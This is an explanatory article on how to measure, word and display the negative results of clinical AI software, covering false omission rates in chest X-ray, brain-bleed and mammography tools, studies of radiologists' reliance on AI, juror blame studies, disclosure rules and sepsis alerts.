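A study's error rate can be misleading even if its error count is correct. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial of Annalise's chest X-ray software at five NHS hospital sites, in which the software analysed live cases but clinicians did not see its output. The software called 12,422 of 63,083 adult X-rays normal. Experts reviewed cases in which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

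The trial's abstract gives the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 examinations. But the software called 50,661 of those abnormal, so they could not have been wrongly called normal. Dividing the 31 misses by the 12,422 examinations it called normal gives 0.25%, or about 1 in 400. A clinician reading a "normal" result needs this second figure. A manager can use the 0.05% to estimate how many such misses to expect among all the X-rays that go through the system, which is about five per 10,000.

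The two rates have a fixed relationship:

FOR = misses per examination ÷ share of examinations called negative.

The software called about a fifth of the X-rays normal, so the rate per examination is about a fifth of the FOR. The gap grows as a tool calls a smaller share of examinations normal. If the software had called only 1,000 X-rays normal and 31 of those results had been wrong, the rate per examination would still be 0.05%, but about one in 32 of its normal results would be wrong.

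The same choice of denominator appears in breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports 20 cancers among examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. It gives this as 0.008% of all 260,739 examinations in the AI group, but it is 0.013% of the 154,891 tagged normal. The difference is smaller here because the AI tagged 59% of examinations as normal. Both figures count only cancers that radiologists pursued despite the AI's tag, so they exclude any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

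### Why the same trial reports an NPV of 94%

An NPV of 94% means that 6% of the "normal" results in the chest X-ray trial were wrong, about 24 times the 0.25% from the expert review. The figures differ because they are based on different definitions of "wrong". For the NPV, a "normal" result counted as wrong whenever the radiologist's report was not normal, whether or not the finding mattered, so an old, healed rib fracture could be enough.

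The published percentages give approximate counts. The software and the reports agreed on "normal" for 18.5% of all X-rays, or about 11,670. That leaves about 750 that the software called normal and the reports did not. Some of these disagreements were labelling errors. Storey and colleagues sorted the reports with a language-processing program and excluded 412 cases that it had labelled wrongly. The second row below assumes that all 412 were among the X-rays the software called normal.

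| Definition of a wrong "normal" | Approximate number | Share of the 12,422 called normal |
|---|---|---|
| The report was labelled abnormal | 750 | 6% |
| The report really was abnormal | 340 | 2.7% |
| Experts judged the miss clinically significant | 31 | 0.25% |

None of these rates is the only correct one, but a hospital that quotes the last one must explain who decided what was clinically significant and how.

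The NPV of 94% is also better than it looks, because about 47% of the X-rays had abnormal reports. Calling every X-ray normal would have given an NPV of only 53%. A "normal" result from this software cut the odds of an abnormal report roughly 14-fold, while a negative from Tool A cut the odds of a bleed 2.5-fold, despite its higher NPV of 98.2%.

Low specificity also lowered the NPV. The software left only 35% of the normal X-rays unflagged, so there were few negatives and its misses made up a larger share of them. If specificity had been 90%, with sensitivity still at 97%, the NPV would have been about 97%.

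### Weak spots behind the average

The false omission rate (FOR) averages over every form of the condition, some of which the software may detect poorly. In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022) followed an Aidoc tool at a Swiss hospital from late 2019. The tool detected 87.2% of bleeds overall, but only 74 of 107 subdural bleeds (69.2%) and 9 of 27 chronic ones (33.3%). Subdural bleeds made up about a quarter of all bleeds and 60% of those the tool missed.

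Newer results are better, though still weaker for subdural bleeding. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of commercial systems. The 2026 meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pooled studies of a wider range of algorithms.

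| Sensitivity by type of bleed | Swiss hospital (2022) | Commercial systems (2025) | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 87.2% | 89.9% | – |
| Within the brain tissue | – | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Within the ventricles | 97.1% | 88.4% | 91.3% |
| Subarachnoid | 80.0% | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Epidural | – | 84.5% | 89.4% |
| Subdural | 69.2% | 83.5% | 88.4% |

The two reviews' figures differ most for subarachnoid bleeding, and the 2026 figure for epidural bleeding has an interval from 68.0% to 97.1%. Pooled figures can also hide a weakness in one product. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, a study of Viz.ai's tool, found a sensitivity of 85.3% overall but 44% for bleeding within the ventricles, which the pooled systems detected well. The 44% comes from a random subset of cases, so it may be based on few bleeds.

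Software has several chances to detect bleeding in a patient who has more than one type. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), a Geneva study, AI detected 97.7% of cases with more than one type of bleed, compared with 84% of all cases. The overall sensitivity is therefore too high for a patient with only one type of bleed.

These differences matter for the 70-year-old who fell, because a subdural bleed is the most likely kind. Suppose 14.3% of a group of patients have a bleed, the prevalence at the Swiss hospital, and every bleed is subdural. With that hospital's subdural sensitivity and its overall specificity of 93.9%, the FOR would be 5.2%, or 1 in 19. With the 2025 subdural sensitivity instead, it would be 2.8%, or 1 in 35. The hospital's actual FOR for all patients was 2.2%, or 1 in 45.

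Before using a subtype figure, a buyer should check which patients it covers. Tombach and colleagues report a subdural sensitivity of 90.1% for a Siemens prototype, calculated only from scans in which the software had already detected some bleeding. The figure therefore measures how well the software identifies the type of bleed and excludes every bleed it missed completely.

### Adding the conditions outside the scope

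The FOR covers only the findings on the software's list, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home cares about anything serious.

Suppose, for illustration, that the FOR for the listed findings is 0.3% and that 4% of patients with a negative output have a serious finding that is not on the list. If the two are independent, the chance that a patient with a negative output has neither a missed listed finding nor a serious unlisted one is 0.997 × 0.96, or 95.7%. The chance of something serious is therefore 4.3%, about 14 times the FOR.

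Whether missed bleeds and unlisted findings are independent makes little difference to the total, which would be 4.0% if every patient with a missed bleed also had an unlisted finding and 4.3% if no patient had both. It matters more that the 4% comes from patients with a negative output. A sudden severe headache without a bleed still has a cause, so unlisted conditions could be more common in patients with such headaches and no bleed than in everyone who has a head CT.

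A better detector would hardly change the total. Halving the FOR would reduce it from 4.3% to 4.1%, and a perfect detector would reduce it to 4.0%. Adding a finding to the software's list, or making sure a person looks for it, could reduce the total more.

Accuracy studies rarely report the second number, and some exclude the patients needed to calculate it. Järlevi and colleagues excluded scans with tumours, which made the test of haemorrhage detection cleaner, but their results cannot show how many negative scans contained a tumour. A primary-care study of chest X-rays, *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, did set out to record diagnoses that the developer had not trained the software to detect. A hospital can make its own estimate by checking the final reports for a few months of scans with negative outputs and counting the serious findings that are not on the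 software's list.

### Uncertain diagnoses and small numbers

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which patients had the condition. The Stockholm team classed 3,517 scans as free of bleeding, without further review, because two radiologists and all three tools had found nothing. The tools had already found eight bleeds that both radiologists missed, so the radiologists and tools could all have missed a few others. If they all missed four, the Aidoc tool's wrong negatives would rise from 17 to 21 and its FOR from 0.46% to 0.57%. The team considered the risk of an undetected significant bleed minimal. Still, a few shared misses distort a good tool's results more than a bad one's, because the good tool has fewer known misses.

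The chest X-ray trial has a similar gap, because experts reviewed the disagreements but not the roughly 11,670 X-rays that both the software and the radiologist called normal. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an external radiologist checked the cases in which AI disagreed with the report and found 47 clinically relevant omissions in the reports on 25,104 X-rays. If one in 1,000 of the X-rays that both called normal in the British trial contained a significant finding, there would be about 12 more misses, and the FOR would rise from 0.25% to 0.35%.

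Antulov and colleagues avoided this problem by having two senior neuroradiologists read all 844 scans without seeing the software's results. That takes far more expert time, so large studies tend to rely on existing reports.

Chance adds further uncertainty, and the amount depends mainly on the number of misses. With 31 misses among 12,422 negatives, the 95% confidence interval for the FOR runs from about 0.17% to 0.35% (1 in 590 to 1 in 280). The Danish study had only eight misses, and its interval runs from 0.6% to 2.7%. In *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, 41 of the 729 head scans that software rated as low probability contained an acute bleed, so the FOR was 5.6%, with an interval from 3.7% to 8.4%. The software withheld a prediction for 16.8% of scans, and the FOR does not apply to those patients.

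Perfect results need the most caution. The study of emergency chest X-rays found a sensitivity and an NPV of 100% for collapsed lung, which was present in 0.38% of patients. At that prevalence, 1,000 X-rays would contain about four cases, and software that found four out of four could have a true sensitivity as low as 40%. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues gave a lower grade to any study with fewer than 20 cases of the condition. (How many negatives a hospital should check after deployment is a separate calculation.)

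A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for bleeds that every reader missed or a new scanner that makes the software less accurate.

### The figure to put beside a negative output

The most useful number is the FOR for the listed findings, measured at the same hospital and given as a count of wrong negatives out of all negatives. The chance before the analysis should accompany it, so that the clinician can see how much the result has changed. The Stockholm team plans to introduce the Aidoc tool, and its own data would support an entry like this:

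> **Chance of a missed bleed:** about 1 in 220 (17 of 3,704 negative scans; 95% interval 0.3% to 0.7%)
>
> **Chance before AI analysis:** about 1 in 22
>
> **Source:** emergency head CTs at this hospital, August to December 2022
>
> **Other serious conditions:** not included; rate not yet measured

The last line should stay separate even after the hospital has measured the rate. A combined figure of 4.3% would not help a radiologist decide whether to look again for a small bleed or search for a tumour. If one type of bleed accounts for most of the misses, the entry should name it and give its rate if there are enough cases to calculate one. The figures describe the software alone, so the chance that a bleed goes unnoticed should be lower once a radiologist has read the scan.

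Sensitivity belongs in the purchasing documents rather than beside a result, because a clinician could easily read "90% sensitivity" as a 10% chance that this patient has a bleed. Experiments on wording and display would need to test whether seeing any error rate changes what clinicians do. The entry also assumes a fixed cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes the false omission rate (FOR), which matters most when no clinician will read the negative cases.

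A hospital that has not yet counted its own errors can estimate its FOR as a range. If 8% of its head CTs show a bleed, and published studies suggest a sensitivity between 85% and 92% with a specificity of 95%, the formula gives 0.7% to 1.4%. The entry could read "estimated at 1 in 70 to 1 in 140, from studies at other hospitals". The Danish result was nearly four times the prediction, which is a reason to replace that estimate with local counts as soon as possible.

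## Wording and displaying the result

A hospital that knows what its software covers, and how often its negative results are wrong, still has to decide what the radiologist will see. It can write "absent" or "not suspected", or show nothing. It can list what the software checked on the screen or behind a button, give the error rate as a percentage or a count, and reveal the result before or after the radiologist reads the scan. There is some experimental evidence on timing and on hiding information, but less on wording.

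### "Absent", "not suspected" or a blank

"Haemorrhage absent" is a claim about the patient, so it is false whenever the software misses a bleed. "Not suspected" and "not detected" remain true in that case because they describe the result of an analysis. "Not detected by AI" is safer than "not suspected" because it shows that the result came from software. If a junior doctor copies "no haemorrhage suspected" into the notes, the next reader could mistake it for a radiologist's opinion.

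Clinicians may not respond to these differences in wording. Neither the chest X-ray experiment nor the mammography experiments compared two wordings of the same negative result, so "not suspected" might have led to as many missed cancers as "Normal".

Some clinicians want an instruction more than a hedged finding. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians emphasised information on how to use and act on an output, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. IDx-DR's negative result included such an instruction, "rescreen in 12 months". For a triage tool, the equivalent would be "read the whole scan as usual". The interviews did not test whether such instructions would help clinicians miss fewer bleeds.

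A blank panel is the worst option for record-keeping because it looks the same after a crash as after a completed analysis. It may have the advantage of being less reassuring than an explicit "Normal". Researchers could test this by showing two groups of radiologists the same scans, some with bleeds the software missed, and giving one group a blank panel and the other a sentence. Meanwhile, a hospital could use a plain status such as "AI analysis complete, nothing flagged", which doesn't sound like a diagnosis but still records that the software ran.

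### One click away

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, recorded which information radiologists chose to open. In an online experiment, 92 radiologists rated 15 mammography cases on the BI-RADS scale of suspicion. They had to press a button to see the AI's suggested rating. Most groups could press another for a heatmap, which colours the areas of the image that supposedly influenced the AI. Some could point at an icon to open a chart of how much features such as the shape of a mass or the patient's age had contributed to the suggestion.

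The radiologists opened the AI's suggestion in 84% of cases and the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. Having to click evidently didn't deter them much when they expected something useful. The chart's less obvious icon may have reduced its use, but the chart also took more effort to interpret. A list of the findings covered is more like the chart than the heatmap, and it barely changes between patients, so few radiologists would probably open it more than once.

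The screen should show anything that could change what the radiologist does next: whether the analysis finished, what it looked for and the most dangerous conditions it left out. Version numbers, validation studies and the full list of findings can go behind a button.

### Percentages and counts

The usual argument for counts over percentages comes from experiments on calculation. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The doctors were right 46% of the time with counts of patients and 10% of the time with percentages. Much of that advantage should disappear when a display gives the false omission rate, because the reader doesn't have to calculate it.

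Counts such as "1 in 22" and "1 in 218" can be confusing because the larger number represents the smaller risk. A common denominator avoids this. For the Aidoc tool in Stockholm, "5 per 1,000 after a negative result, 45 per 1,000 before" is easy to compare, and "0.5%, down from 4.5%" is nearly as clear. Stating how many results are wrong is probably more important than stating how many are right, because "99.5% correct" makes even a weak detector look excellent.

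Neither format necessarily changes how carefully people search. The students in Skitka's flight experiment thought their automated aid was less reliable than it was, but still failed to check the gauges.

### One negative result written three ways

The 70-year-old who fell has had a head CT. The software has finished its analysis and flagged nothing. The hospital could display this result in at least three ways.

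**Version A, blank**

> AI result:

**Version B, bare negative**

> AI result: no intracranial haemorrhage suspected

**Version C, negative with a coverage statement**

> **AI analysis complete: no bleed flagged. Read the whole scan as usual.**
>
> **Looked for:** acute subdural, epidural or subarachnoid bleeding; bleeding in the brain tissue or ventricles
>
> **Did not look for:** anything else, including chronic subdural haematoma, skull fracture, tumour and stroke caused by a clot
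>
> **Images used:** CT without contrast, 1 mm slices, current scan only
>
> **Missed bleeds:** about 14 per 1,000 scans with this result, compared with 85 bleeds per 1,000 scans before AI analysis; half of those missed were small subarachnoid bleeds

The rates in version C come from *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, which covers scans read by a British teleradiology company. The software missed 16 bleeds, or 14.3% of all bleeds, and wrongly flagged 69 scans, or 5.7% of those without a bleed. These figures imply about 112 bleeds among 1,320 scans, and roughly 1,160 negative results, of which 16 were wrong. The auditing radiologists did not report any of the 16 missed bleeds as significant, so the count overstates the danger to patients. A hospital would substitute its own figures.

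The radiologist learns nothing from Version A, not even whether the software ran. Version B is accurate if the software writes it only after completing the analysis. But an emergency doctor worried about a fracture or an old subdural bleed could find it more reassuring than they should.

Version C corrects that, but it is about 80 words long. Reading it in full for 40 scans would take a radiologist more than ten minutes of the shift, and the radiologist would soon stop reading it because the text hardly varies. The list of omissions could also mislead readers into thinking that the conditions it doesn't name are less important.

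Version C is the best record, and it is also the best display for a doctor who sees the software's results only occasionally. For a radiologist who sees dozens a day, it would be better to show only the first line, with the rest a click away, and to add a line only when something is unusual, such as thick slices or a partly failed analysis. These judgments are based on reasoning about how people read screens and still need to be tested with real missed bleeds.

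### Explanations and heatmaps

Developers often propose explanations to protect against wrong AI output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

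| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased AI (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this evidence of the fault but mostly failed to use it.

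Heatmaps did better in a 2026 mammography study led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. As AuntMinnieEurope describes it, six radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart. The team shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category without telling the radiologists. When the AI's advice came first, they followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

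That halving probably overstates the effect of heatmaps. The team's statistical model gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56, which would reduce 36.1% to only about 24%. The heatmap session also came last, after the radiologists had one session to notice that the AI was often wrong.

A more basic problem is that the team created the errors by altering the recommendation, but apparently kept the heatmap from the original analysis. A radiologist could therefore have seen a brightly coloured mass beside a falsely low rating and noticed the contradiction. When software really misses a cancer, its heatmap is likely to be faint in the same place, so it will agree with the rating. This may explain why Jabbour and colleagues, whose explanations came from the biased models themselves, found so little benefit. It cannot be the only reason, because a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps in Rezazade Mehrizi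 and colleagues' experiment, and those made no significant difference to errors either.

Heatmaps are a poor way to catch false negatives. They can help a radiologist reject a false alarm by showing that the software reacted to an artefact, but when the software has missed a bleed, there may be nothing to highlight.

### Warnings about the software's limits

A coverage statement is a kind of warning, so the most relevant experiments warned clinicians and then counted their errors. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues ran a similar experiment. Before the reading began, they randomly assigned some radiologists to watch a video in which medical AI experts described the technology's pitfalls, its strengths or both. Another group saw no video. The AI suggested 30 ratings, one for each breast, and the team had made eight of them wrong, four too low and four too high.

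The warning made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Across the whole experiment, including the groups that tested explanations, they rated 78% of breasts correctly when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. The 92 participants were divided into seven groups of only about 13, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Most had never used AI or older detection software.

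The video described AI's faults in general and left the radiologists to guess which suggestions were affected, whereas a coverage statement such as "Chronic subdural haematoma not checked" identifies something specific to look for. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on a training video or a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, but weaker evidence against a specific statement beside the AI's result.

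None of these experiments tested whether placing a statement of limits beside a negative output changes how many cases clinicians miss. That test is the most direct way to find out whether version C is safer than version B.

### Reading the scan first

Karraz and Shahin claim that a first reading cannot help when the AI finds nothing. To support this, they imagine a radiology department whose software detects 95% of lung nodules. If the software flags a region, the radiologist must document an independent assessment before seeing the finding. If it flags nothing, the radiologist does not have to do this, and the nodules the software missed get less scrutiny.

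A rule that requires radiologists to write an assessment only when the AI flags something also reveals the AI's result, because they can infer it from whether they have to write one. If the department required a first reading of every X-ray before releasing any AI result, the nodules the AI missed would get the same independent reading as those it flagged.

Even if radiologists always read the images before seeing the AI's result, this would prevent only some errors. A negative result they haven't seen should not make them search less, but they can still change their minds after seeing it. In the Milan study, radiologists gave up a correct first impression for the AI's wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), almost as often as they followed wrong advice shown first. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, participants tended to open the AI's suggestion in the second half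 of their reading time, but its errors still influenced them heavily.

Experiments with older software give some support for showing the result later. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite mammography experiments in which a poorly performing detection aid did significant harm when its marks were visible from the start. In others they cite, readers worked faster when the marks appeared immediately but found fewer cancers.

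A hospital could add a rule for cases where a radiologist records a suspected bleed and the AI then returns a negative result. To withdraw the suspicion, the radiologist would need a reason from the images or a colleague's opinion. It would then take more effort to withdraw a suspicion because of an AI result than to add one. The rule would cause more false alarms, including some that the software would have helped the radiologist dismiss correctly.

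Triage software makes it hard to hide the AI's result from the radiologist, because an urgent notification has to arrive before anyone has read the scan. The radiologist knows when a scan has been flagged, and may guess from the lack of a notification that the AI found nothing. The hospital can still withhold the explicit negative result until the radiologist has saved a preliminary impression. This adds a click or a short note to each scan but doesn't require a second full reading.

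Emergency radiologists may need less protection than the mammography experiments suggest. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the AI missed. If their sensitivity had fallen by 32 percentage points, as it did for the Nottingham mammography readers, they would have missed about 14 of them. This is encouraging if the study could detect bleeds that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

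### How mock jurors judge a shared miss

The display may also affect who is blamed when a radiologist and the AI miss the same bleed. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a radiologist in a fictional malpractice case. In the study, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*). Each person read one of five versions of the case. Some learned the AI's false omission rate (FOR), and others its false discovery rate, the share of positive outputs that are wrong.

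| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided against the radiologist: bleed | Sided against the radiologist: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; FOR of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its positives are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors told only that the AI result was negative judged the radiologist about as harshly as when no AI was involved. In the bleed case, the share who sided against the radiologist was 6 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Telling jurors the AI's false omission rate (FOR) as well lowered that share by another 16 points. With about 130 jurors in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that drop is roughly 4 to 28 points. In the cancer case, the FOR lowered the share by only 7 points, which chance could explain.

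In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people often think AI is "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes errors. Another explanation is that jurors thought it reasonable to trust a tool with an FOR as low as 1%. If sympathy explains the effect, disclosing an FOR of 10% should still help the radiologist, but if the low rate explains it, disclosure could hurt. A hospital whose software has a high FOR should not assume that disclosure will protect its staff.

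The jurors also learned the rate after the harm had occurred. With version C on the screen, a patient's lawyer could argue that the radiologist was warned about missed subarachnoid bleeds and failed to look for a bleed. The experiment did not cover that situation.

The team's 2026 follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, examined whether jurors' judgments depended on when the radiologist read the scan. Acting as jurors, 282 participants considered the case of a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist concluded that there was none. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the jurors told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140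 (52.9%) of those told that the radiologist had read it both before and after.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the procedure. Because the AI had flagged the bleed, the result does not show that a first reading would help a radiologist who missed a bleed after the AI reported none. It still gives hospitals a legal motive to record first readings, which could also help patients.

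Co-author Grayson Baird warned in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the legal risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up. That pressure applies mainly when the AI flags a finding. Neither study tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who reported a bleed despite a negative AI result and turned out to be wrong.

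### Labels and disclosure rules

Several organisations have designed standard labels for clinical AI. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation created the Model Facts label, first for its Sepsis Watch model, and allows anyone to adapt it. According to the institute's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, the US government cited the label several times in HTI-1, a rule on electronic health records, and the institute then updated the label to match. The Coalition for Health AI published a similar model card. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* describes an example card for Aidoc's haemorrhage tool. The card includes a warning that the preview image in a notification is for prioritising scans, not diagnosis.

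These labels describe a model in general. They can supply the scope and error rate for a coverage statement, but they can't record whether the software finished analysing a particular patient's scan.

HTI-1 made some of this disclosure compulsory. From January 2025, certified record software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's purpose, intended patients, known limits and performance. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) used the slogan "show me the source attributes!" to encourage clinicians to ask for them.

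The US government has now withdrawn the requirement. The new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance was costly, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change.

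The requirement had not worked very well. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* examined public reports by 35 developers on risks, governance and other attributes. The reports were inconsistent and often incomplete, yet all 35 developers were certified.

Clinicians seldom opened the cards, but that is a weak reason to abolish them. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety. Those staff will now have to ask for the information in purchase contracts. Clinicians' lack of interest could equally have justified moving two or three lines from the card to the screen.

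The European Union's AI Act imposes related duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions covering a system's purpose, tested accuracy and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Neither article requires a statement beside each negative result, and an 81-page user guide might satisfy much of Article 13. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest, so buyers should check the current date before citing these duties in a contract.

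### Breast density notices

In the US, a negative mammogram result already comes with a compulsory statement of the test's limits. Dense breast tissue can hide a cancer on a mammogram and raises a woman's risk of developing one. Since September 2024, the FDA has required every US mammography centre to tell each patient whether her breasts are dense and explain why it matters. Centres must also tell women with dense breasts that other imaging tests may help find cancers. Many states had introduced their own notices earlier, with different wording, so researchers could compare them.

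*Association of State Dense Breast Notification Laws With Supplemental Testing and Cancer Detection* (Busch et al., 2019) analysed 1.4 million screening mammograms from privately insured women aged 40 to 59. States that required dense breast notices to mention the possible benefits of further screening had 10.5 more ultrasound examinations and 0.37 more detected cancers per 1,000 mammograms than states without a notification law. Notices that did not have to mention further screening had no significant effect on either.

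The cancer figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.69. It implies one extra cancer for every 28 extra ultrasounds, far more than ultrasound screening usually finds, so chance or other changes in those states may have inflated it. The ultrasound figure is more believable and shows that a notice can change what happens after a negative result.

Breast density notices go mainly to patients, who receive one after each mammogram, while a radiologist might see a coverage statement 40 times in a shift. Radiologists therefore might not respond to coverage statements. But the comparison with density notices suggests that they would be more likely to act on "not checked for chronic subdural haematoma: look for one" than on "may not detect all haemorrhages".

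### Warnings that only shift the blame

A manufacturer can also use a warning to protect itself. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, a review, notes little precedent for holding the organisations behind large language models liable for wrong medical advice, partly because many of the models include disclaimers or suggest consulting a professional. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes; the clinician is responsible for the diagnosis" is easy for the manufacturer to add but doesn't help a radiologist decide where to look.

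A useful warning gives clinicians information they lack and can act on, such as which kind of bleed the software misses most often. It also commits the manufacturer or hospital to a claim that others can check. Unlike a general disclaimer, a stated rate of 14 missed bleeds per 1,000 negatives can be discredited by an audit that finds 40.

Even an informative warning can be unfair if the clinician cannot act on it. The clinicians Mingels and Penders studied reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors in AI output. If a hospital displays "read the whole scan as usual" but schedules more scans per hour because it has bought AI, the radiologist is responsible for a full reading without having time to do one.

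## Sepsis alerts, where the negative output is silence

A radiologist gets one AI result per scan, and the hospital can choose the words that go with it. A sepsis model recalculates a patient's risk throughout the stay, and staff usually see a result only when it triggers an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 scores. Most patients there never scored high enough for an alert at the threshold the team studied, so all their scores were negative outputs that nobody saw.

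### From the patient's record to an alert

Researchers have tested the Epic Sepsis Model more than most other sepsis models. Epic Systems sells the record software that many US hospitals use, and its model takes data such as the patient's age, laboratory results and medication directly from the record. Version 1, from 2018, is a form of logistic regression. Version 2, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Both versions give a score from 0 to 100, typically every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis.

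Each hospital then chooses a threshold and decides who receives the alert. The same score can mean different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that detecting 60% of sepsis cases with version 2 required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

Simpler alerts follow a fixed rule. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one that fired when a patient met at least two criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), such as a fast heart rate or a fever, and had one sign of organ failure. A nurse who knows the rule can check why the alert has not fired. The nurse has no practical way to do this with a model that combines dozens of inputs.

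### Reasons for silence

Researchers at the University of California San Diego built COMPOSER and introduced it in two emergency departments. Its alert rules are unusually well documented. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) lists several conditions that stop an alert from appearing. The table combines them with examples from Epic's model.

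| Reason for silence | Example |
|---|---|
| The model rates the risk as low | The score stays below the threshold, correctly or not |
| Data are missing or old | Epic advised discarding version 2 scores from the first hour if no blood count was available |
| The patient is outside the monitored group | COMPOSER's alerts stopped when emergency nurses were no longer caring for the patient |
| A rule suppresses the alert | If a nurse answered "no infection suspected", COMPOSER's alert stayed off for 8 hours |
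| Nobody has opened the chart | COMPOSER's alert appeared only when a nurse opened the patient's record |
| Treatment has begun | COMPOSER sent no alert once staff had started the standard package of sepsis tests and treatments |
| The model abstains | COMPOSER labels unfamiliar data "indeterminate" |

Missing data can make a sick patient look well. COMPOSER reuses the last recorded value of each measurement until a new one arrives, and gives less weight to older values. If a measurement has never been taken, it uses an average. A patient whose lactate (a blood chemical that often rises in sepsis) has never been tested is therefore treated as having an average lactate. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues warned in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) that a low score caused by missing data could create false confidence.

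That confidence could also keep the score low. If staff check vital signs less often because of a low score, as in Karraz and Shahin's example of AI omission trust, the model gets fewer new measurements and is less likely to detect that the patient is getting worse.

### One patient's night

Suppose a 72-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. The hospital's model calculates a score every 15 minutes from the latest recorded values and sends an alert when the score reaches 25. If a nurse responds to an alert with "no infection suspected", the system mutes further alerts for eight hours. The scores below are invented.

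| Time | What happens | Score | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | Her heart rate is 112 after a walk to the bathroom | 27 | An alert, which the nurse dismisses |
| 01:00 | She has a temperature of 38.6°C and a heart rate of 108 | 31 | Nothing |
| 03:00 | Paracetamol has lowered her temperature | 19 | Nothing |
| 05:00 | The mute ends, but she is asleep and nobody takes new measurements | 19 | Nothing |
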